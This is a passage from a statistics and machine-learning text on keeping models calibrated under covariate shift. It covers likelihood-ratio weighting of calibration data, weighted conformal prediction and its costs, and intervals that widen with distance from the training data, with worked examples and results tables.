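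| 90% | 1.82 | 2.64 | 82% |
| 96% | 1.26 | 1.52 | 93% |

The uncertainty grows from 12 points where there are labels to 19 points where there are none, even if the straight line is exactly right. DAC reports a single confidence without this range. With several layers, DAC must also use the same 100 labels to estimate how much each layer's distance should count.

One could fit DAC to a noisy calibration set, which would provide labelled examples at greater distances. This would replace part of the extrapolation with measurement, but only for shifts that resemble noise. Labels from the new population are more informative. Wang and colleagues report that their refinement helps most under covariate shift when calibration examples from that population reveal the local errors. In the example above, 400 labelled cases at s = 0.8 would give the accuracy there to within about 4 points, without assuming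 anything about the line.

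## Reweighting the calibration data and conformal prediction

Inputs from a new population are often available immediately, but their labels can take years. For example, a hospital has its current patients' ages and measurements before it learns which of them will have a heart attack. Under covariate shift, these unlabelled inputs can be enough to correct the old calibration data. The correction weights each calibration example by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common such inputs are in use as in training. The same weights extend conformal prediction, a way of building intervals with guaranteed average coverage, to the new population. Both methods need calibration examples in the regions where the new inputs lie.

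### Why weighting corrects the calibration loss

Recalibration methods such as temperature scaling minimise an average loss over the calibration examples. Let L(x) be the average loss at input x over the outcomes that occur there. Under covariate shift, outcomes at x have the same distribution in both populations, so L(x) is the same too. If w(x) is the likelihood ratio, then

average loss in use = Σ P_use(x) × L(x) = Σ P_train(x) × w(x) × L(x).

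The last sum is an average over the training population, so we can estimate it from the old labelled examples by multiplying each example's loss by w(x). The second equality fails if some input occurs in use but never in training, because that input drops out of the last sum.

Suppose the earlier classifier, which is right on 90% of dense cases and 60% of sparse ones, has two classes and a logit lead of 4 on every input. If 10% of the calibration cases are sparse, ordinary temperature scaling gives T = 2.1 and a confidence of 87%. If half of the new cases are sparse, the weighted loss gives T = 3.6 and a confidence of 75%, which matches the accuracy on the new mix. But the single temperature still gives dense and sparse cases the same confidence, so that confidence is right only on average.

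### Estimating the ratio

The usual estimate comes from a discriminator, the kind of classifier described earlier that tells new inputs from old ones and gives a probability p that an input is new. If the two samples differ in size, its odds need a correction:

w(x) ≈ p/(1 − p) × (number of calibration inputs) / (number of new inputs).

With 1,000 calibration inputs and 4,000 new ones, p = 0.8 gives a ratio of 4 × 0.25 = 1.

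When p is close to 1, a small change in p changes the odds p/(1 − p) a lot. The odds are 49 at p = 0.98, 99 at p = 0.99 and 999 at p = 0.999. The discriminator therefore has to be well calibrated itself, and its largest errors tend to occur where calibration examples are rarest. Common safeguards are to cap the weights, rescale them to an average of 1, or flatten them by raising each to a power below 1.

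Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, estimate the ratio from a network's feature vectors instead of pixels. The two populations overlap more in feature space, so the weights vary less. Some of their networks had been trained to make the features of the two populations look alike. If that training succeeded completely, the discriminator could not tell the populations apart and every weight would be 1, which would remove the correction even if the network was still miscalibrated on the new data.

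### Weighted recalibration on images

Pampari and Ermon added such weights to temperature scaling and Platt scaling. The table gives the ECE in percentage points for temperature scaling on some of their tasks. The last column shows the ECE that temperature scaling would reach with labels from the new population.

| Shift | No recalibration | Unweighted | Weighted | With new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
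| Two CIFAR-10 classes, mix changed from 1:4 to 4:1 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Handwritten digits, MNIST to USPS | 20.6 | 19.6 | 13.0 | 4.2 |
| Office objects, webcam to Amazon | 4.5 | 13.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Office objects, Amazon to webcam | 3.6 | 4.5 | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| Household objects, product photographs to clip art | 15.8 | 28.7 | 26.8 | 3.8 |

In the first row, weighting did nearly as well as new labels, but Pampari and Ermon used the true weights (4 for one class and 0.25 for the other), which they knew because they had set the class mix themselves. A change in class mix is a covariate shift only if the image practically determines its class.

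The other rows use estimated weights, with mixed results. Across twelve shifts between four collections of household objects, weighting improved Platt scaling in eleven and made no difference in one. It improved temperature scaling in six and worsened it in six. When they added enough noise to the true weights in a controlled test, calibration became worse than with no recalibration. They suggest that the discriminator overfitted in the transfer from Amazon to webcam images, where one collection was much larger than the other.

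### The expectation consistency loss

A model can stay calibrated under covariate shift without any correction. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that calibration at a given confidence stays the same if and only if the inputs that receive that confidence have the same average true class probabilities before and after the shift.

In their example, the confidence is 1 − 0.25x² and the true probability is 1 − 0.5|x|. At both x = −1 and x = 1, the confidence is 0.75 and the true probability is 0.5. Moving the population from mostly negative to mostly positive values of x therefore leaves the classifier 25 points overconfident at that confidence level. More generally, a classifier with no grouping loss keeps the same calibration curve under any covariate shift, because all inputs with the same confidence have the same true probability.

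Dong and colleagues turn the condition into a training loss. They add a second output layer on the network's features, which estimates the true class probabilities from the labelled data. Within each confidence bin, the loss measures the distance between this layer's average output on the old inputs and on the new ones, and it weights each bin by its share of the new inputs. Training on this loss together with cross-entropy pushes the network to give the same confidence to inputs with similar estimated accuracy. The method doesn't need a likelihood ratio.

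They evaluated the loss on three collections of digits, training on two and testing on the third. The table gives the ECE in percentage points for the small network LeNet-5. TransCal uses importance weights, PseudoCal recalibrates on mixtures of new images, and DRL trains for unfavourable distributions.

| New digits | Plain | TransCal | PseudoCal | DRL | Expectation consistency | With new labels |
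|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.3 | 26.9 | 9.1 | 22.3 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| USPS | 22.9 | 21.8 | 8.9 | 15.5 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 61.9 | 63.7 | 52.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 | 1.0 |

The new loss had the lowest error of these methods in eight of the nine combinations of three networks and three datasets. Its lead over the best alternative was small, but the best alternative changed from PseudoCal on the handwritten digits to DRL on the house numbers. Accuracy rose or fell by at most about two points.

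The errors on house numbers remain large, between 21 and 38 points. A likely reason is that the second output layer learns only from the old labels. The loss avoids extreme weights, but the layer's estimates are still extrapolations wherever the new images differ strongly from the old ones.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the 1990s, gives a coverage guarantee for any model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe its simplest version, split conformal prediction. For an allowed miss rate α, it has four steps:

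1. Split the labelled data into a training part and a calibration part with n examples, and fit a model to the training part.
2. Compute a score for each calibration example that is high when the model fits it badly. For regression, the usual score is |outcome − prediction|.
3. Sort the n scores and let q be the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new input, report the interval from prediction − q to prediction + q.

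With 99 calibration examples and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. If the new case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with the 99 calibration scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the interval contains the outcome. This reasoning doesn't depend on the model's quality, so a bad model still gets the right coverage, but with wide intervals.

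A finite 90% interval needs at least nine calibration examples. With eight, the threshold in step 3 would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the interval must be infinite to guarantee 90% coverage.

The score determines how the interval's width varies between inputs. The absolute error gives every input the same width, however sparse the data around it are. Dividing the error by a predicted standard deviation makes the width vary. For a classifier, one can score each class as 1 minus its predicted probability and report every class whose score is at most q.

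### Conformal prediction with weights

The ranks are no longer equally likely if the new case comes from a different population. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this with the likelihood ratio. Suppose that one sees the n calibration cases and the new case in a pile, without knowing which is the new one. The chance that it is a particular case is then proportional to that case's ratio. So calibration score i gets the share

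w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

where x is the new input. The new case gets the remaining share, w(x) divided by the same sum. Its score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. The cut-off q is the smallest value at which the shares of the scores up to q add up to 1 − α.

When all the weights are equal, the method is the same as ordinary conformal prediction. Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change the prediction sets, so the ratio estimate needs no correction for the sizes of the two samples. If the weights use the true ratio, average coverage in the new population is at least 1 − α for any number of calibration examples.

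Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with five inputs such as frequency and air speed. In each of 5,000 random splits, they used a quarter of the data to fit a linear regression, a quarter to calibrate it and half to test it. They shifted the test data by resampling it to favour low frequencies and high values of one thickness measurement. The target coverage for the intervals was 90%.

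| Test cases | Method | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unweighted | 90.2% |
| Shifted | Unweighted | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Weights estimated by logistic regression | 91.0% |
| Shifted | Weights estimated by a random forest | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more from split to split with weights than without. The random-forest weights also produced some much longer intervals. In about 2% of cases the forest gave a probability of 1 that an input was new, which would have made the weight infinite, so its probabilities were limited to between 0.01 and 0.99.

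This test is favourable because there are only five inputs, the logarithm of the true ratio is linear, as logistic regression assumes, and every shifted test case comes from the original data. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2024) uses the same weights to build whole predictive distributions instead of intervals. Its simulations indicate good calibration, which the paper conjectures but does not prove.

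### What weighting costs

Suppose that sparse cases make up 2% of 1,000 calibration examples but 51% of the new population. The 980 dense examples then have a weight of 0.49/0.98 = 0.5 each, and the 20 sparse ones have a weight of 0.51/0.02 = 25.5. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (980 × 0.5² + 20 × 25.5²) = 1,000,000 / 13,250 ≈ 75.

The weighted data are about as informative as 75 examples from the new population, because 20 examples carry just over half of the weight. If the model is right on 90% of cases where training data are dense and 60% where they are sparse, the weighted estimate of its overall accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. With 1,000 labelled examples from the new population, the margin would be under 3 points. In the aerofoil experiment, cutting an unweighted calibration set to the effective sample size of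 the weighted one reproduced the extra variation in coverage almost exactly.

Now suppose there are only 100 calibration examples, 98 dense and 2 sparse. Their weights sum to 98 × 0.5 + 2 × 25.5 = 100. A new sparse case has a weight of 25.5, so its share of the total is 25.5/125.5, or about 20%. The calibration scores have the remaining 80%, so no finite cut-off reaches 90% and the interval is infinite. A new dense case has a share of only 0.5%, so its interval is finite.

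The infinite interval is correct for a method that assumes nothing about the errors, because two outcomes from the sparse region can't establish where 90% of the others lie. If new sparse cases always had larger errors than the calibration cases, any finite cut-off could miss with a probability of 20%, twice the allowed rate. A finite interval needs either an assumption, such as a limit on how large errors can be, or more data. Without such an assumption, the weights here would have to sum to at least 9 × 25.5, or about 230, which would take around 230 calibration examples.

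Where the calibration data contain no examples, the true ratio is infinite and the guarantee doesn't apply, but the estimated ratio can still be finite. If a random forest's probability stops at 0.99 and the two samples are equally large, the largest possible weight is 99. If the calibration weights sum to 1,000, a new case with this weight gets 9% of the total weight, just below the 10% that would make its interval infinite. The method would then return a finite interval for an 80-year-old, calculated entirely from the errors on younger people.

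The effect on average coverage can be large. In the older Framingham cohort, 27% of participants were above the age range of the original sample. If the intervals cover 90% of the remaining cases, overall coverage could be anywhere from 66% to 93%, and no choice of weights can narrow that range.

### Average coverage and coverage at each input

Even with the true weights and plenty of data, the guarantee holds only on average over the new population. In the example with 51% sparse cases, suppose errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 in the dense region and 3 in the sparse region. The table shows four ways to set 90% intervals, ignoring sampling error.

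| Intervals | Half-width, dense | Half-width, sparse | Coverage, dense | Coverage, sparse | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One width, unweighted | 1.7 | 1.7 | 91% | 43% | 66% |
| One width, weighted | 3.9 | 3.9 | over 99.9% | 80% | 90% |
| Separate calibration | 1.6 | 4.9 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Shortest on average | 2.0 | 4.2 | 96% | 84% | 90% |

Weighting restores average coverage but leaves coverage too low for the sparse cases. Calibrating each region separately fixes this and lowers the average half-width from 3.9 to 3.3.

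The last row follows a rule from *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Li, 2026). Li proves that, among methods with the same kind of average guarantee, ranking possible outcomes by their probability density at the given input gives the shortest expected length. The likelihood ratio affects the calibration but not this ranking. The theorem assumes that both the ratio and the density are known. In the example, the rule shortens the average half-width to 3.2 by allowing more misses in the sparse region, where covering an extra outcome takes more width. Minimising average length can therefore worsen calibration where data are sparse.

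Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs by Vovk (2012) and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman (2014) that no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage at every single input for every possible distribution. A method with that guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length at every input value that has zero probability of occurring exactly, which includes every value of a continuous measurement.

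A finite dataset cannot rule out unusual outcomes in a very small region. Around any input, there is a neighbourhood so small that the calibration set almost certainly contains no example from it. The outcomes there could be anything, and the data would look the same. A method with a guarantee for every distribution has to allow for all these possibilities.

Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues (2019) found that most of the weaker requirements they studied have the same problem. One such requirement is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 2% of the population, without naming the groups in advance. Aiming for 99.8% coverage overall achieves this, because even if all the misses fell in a single group of 2%, that group's miss rate would be 0.2/2 = 10%. They showed that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions. For a few groups chosen in advance, such as the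 two regions in the table, calibrating each group separately works if each has enough examples.

Localised conformal prediction treats the neighbourhood of an input x₀ as the new population and gives each calibration example a weight that shrinks with its distance from x₀. These weights are a likelihood ratio that the user chooses rather than estimates. The weighted method then guarantees 90% coverage on average over cases drawn from that neighbourhood.

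Because the neighbourhood moves with the new input, the new case always lies exactly at the centre, while the calibration cases are scattered around it. The new case and the calibration cases are therefore not quite comparable. Angelopoulos and colleagues include a randomised version that restores the guarantee by placing the centre at a random point near the new input.

If the weight is 1 within a fixed radius and 0 outside it, the method calibrates only on the neighbours within that radius. With 20 neighbours, a 90% interval uses the 19th smallest of their scores. With fewer than nine, the interval is infinite. In a sparse region, the options are therefore to accept an infinite interval or to widen the neighbourhood until it includes cases whose errors may be different.

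### Coverage from one calibration set

The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets one might have collected. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) studies the coverage from a single fixed set. Even without a shift, about half of all large calibration sets give less than the stated coverage.

For a large number m of calibration examples, the variance of this coverage is approximately

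[α² × (average of w² in the calibration population) + (1 − 2α) × M] / m.

M is the average over new cases of w if the interval misses the outcome and 0 otherwise. In the example with 1,000 examples and an effective sample size of 75, the average of w² is 13.25. If misses are equally common everywhere, the coverage has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If they all occur in the sparse region, as nearly all do with one weighted width in the table above, the standard deviation is about 4.7 points. Without weights, it would be 0.9 points.

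The remedy is to aim for higher coverage than needed. Pournaderi derives how much higher, assuming one knows the ratio and an upper limit on it. The increase depends mainly on the average ratio among the new cases where it is highest, not on the single largest value. One simulation used 2,000 calibration examples, a target of 95% coverage and a maximum ratio of about 4. The standard weighted intervals fell short of the target for 48% of calibration sets, while the corrected ones fell short for 0.1% and were 13% wider.

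An older alternative, rejection sampling, keeps each calibration example with a probability proportional to its weight and treats the kept examples as an ordinary calibration set from the new population. In the same simulation, its coverage fell short for 3.7% of calibration sets, within the allowed 5%, and its intervals were only 10% wider. It did worse when a few examples had very large weights, because it then discards almost all the others.

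How quickly the error in coverage shrinks with more data depends on the shift. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, proves that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m if and only if the average of w² is finite. Suppose there is a single input, normally distributed with the same mean in training and in use, and its variance in training is 1. The average of w² is then finite if the variance in use is below 2, and infinite otherwise. If the variance in use is 3, and the scores meet a further condition, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m^(1/3). Halving it then takes about eight times as much data, instead of four times.

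### Estimated and clipped ratios

An error in the ratio harms coverage only if it is related to the size of the model's errors. In a simulation with five inputs, Pournaderi estimated the ratio by logistic regression from 250 old and 250 new inputs. The estimated population differed from the true one by 5.8 points in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. Coverage was off by only about 0.3 points, because most of the difference was only weakly related to the scores.

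A kernel density estimate from 1,000 inputs of each kind differed by 19 points, and again reduced coverage by only about 0.3 points. Its largest weight, however, was 36, while the true maximum was about 4. The correction for a single calibration set was then 20 points, more than the allowed miss rate of 10%, so the certified intervals were infinite. A bad estimate of the ratio can therefore make a guarantee useless while barely affecting coverage.

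Estimating the ratio from the calibration inputs instead of separate data makes little difference for large samples. For ratio models with a fixed number of parameters, such as logistic regression, Pournaderi finds that coverage can even vary less with a ratio estimated from the calibration inputs than with the true ratio. The estimated weights partly correct for chance imbalances in the calibration set. Measuring the remaining variation by resampling requires re-estimating the weights in each resample.

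Clipping caps every weight at a chosen limit. This makes the results more stable but introduces a bias, which we can calculate if we know the ratio. For example, a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the training population and about 1% of the new one has a ratio of 21. With a limit of 1, the bias is one percentage point, and aiming for 96% coverage instead of 95% allows for it.

A calibration set of 2,000 examples contains, on average, one from this subgroup. At that size, rejection sampling with weights clipped at that limit gave valid intervals 12% wider than the standard weighted ones, compared with 37% wider without clipping. With 20,000 examples, the best method used the full weights and widened the intervals by 5%.

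Clipping the weights protects coverage only on average across all new cases. If the subgroup makes up about 1% of new cases, the intervals could miss every one of its outcomes and still have 95% coverage overall. When the sparse cases are the ones that matter, it is better to leave their weights unclipped and accept wide or infinite intervals for them.

### Fewer dimensions before weighting

Weighting requires far more calibration data when many inputs shift at once. If the mean of a normal input with a standard deviation of 1 shifts by μ, the average of w² is exp(μ²), or 2.7 for a shift of 1. For independent inputs these averages multiply, so ten inputs that each shift by 1 give exp(10), about 22,000. A calibration set of 22,000 examples would then have an effective sample size of about one.

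Much of this loss may be avoidable. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an example with two independent inputs, where the outcome is the first input plus noise and only the second input shifts. If the second input shifts by 2.5, the average of w² exceeds 500. But if the model and its scores ignore that input, calibration needs no weights, because the relation between the first input and the outcome is the same in both populations.

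The method therefore compresses the inputs into a shorter summary and computes the ratio for the summary. But compression can turn a covariate shift into a change in P(Y|X), where X is now the summary. Suppose two kinds of input are equally common in training, with average outcomes of 0 and 3, and only the first kind occurs in use. If the summary doesn't distinguish them, its distribution stays the same and every weight is 1, even though the average outcome for that summary has fallen from 1.5 to 0.

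Pournaderi calls this change "leakage" and proves that coverage falls by at most its average size, measured in total variation. In a simulation with 500 calibration examples, reducing the inputs to one dimension cut the share of infinite intervals from 37.8% to 8.0%. Average coverage was 92.3% for a target of 90%. In other tests, summaries learned from data sometimes failed. The weights that Pampari and Ermon compute from network features carry the same risk, because the features may omit something that affects the outcome.

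Reducing the inputs to one characteristic loses nothing when the two populations differ only in how common that characteristic is. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of two hospitals with different shares of female patients. If the other inputs have the same distribution within each sex, the ratio for all the inputs together equals the ratio for sex alone. If women make up 50% of the calibration data and 80% of the patients in use, every woman has a weight of 1.6 and every man a weight of 0.4, however many other inputs there are.

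### Intervals that widen with distance

Assuming how errors grow with distance from the training data can give finite intervals outside the calibration data. Chen and Ferson (2026) do this for regression in *Conformalised Imprecise Inference for Robust Extrapolation under Limited Data*. They measure each input's Mahalanobis distance from the training data and the mismatch between prediction and outcome on calibration cases. Many of these cases are near the edge of the data. They then fit two polynomials in distance that enclose the mismatches from above and below. Within the training range, the method uses the midpoint of the two curves to widen a prediction, and beyond that range it uses the upper curve.

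Its output is a probability box, a pair of limits between which the true cumulative distribution should lie. In one test with 40 training points from a noisy cubic curve between −4 and 4, the band still contained the observations out to −8 and 8.

Chen and Ferson also tested the method on eight standard datasets, holding out the cases furthest from the centre. The table shows three of these datasets. Breadth is the area between the two limits divided by the range that holds the middle 90% of outcomes.

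| Dataset | Coverage, network with a learned variance | Coverage, sampled Bayesian network | Coverage, widened predictions | Breadth of widened predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 46% | 89% | 100% | 1.2 |
| Boston housing | 15% | 94% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Concrete | 62% | 99% | 100% | 13.0 |

The widened predictions had 100% coverage on all eight datasets, both near the data and far from it. But a breadth of 13 means the uncertainty is many times larger than the normal variation in outcomes, and on two other datasets the breadth was about 75 and 242. On five of the eight datasets, the sampled Bayesian network already reached 100% coverage on the distant cases without widening.

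Unlike the weighted method with a known ratio, this method has no coverage guarantee that holds for every distribution. The upper polynomial is based on errors within the calibration data, and the method assumes that it still applies beyond them. The intervals will eventually be too narrow if errors grow faster than the polynomial, and far wider than necessary if errors level off.
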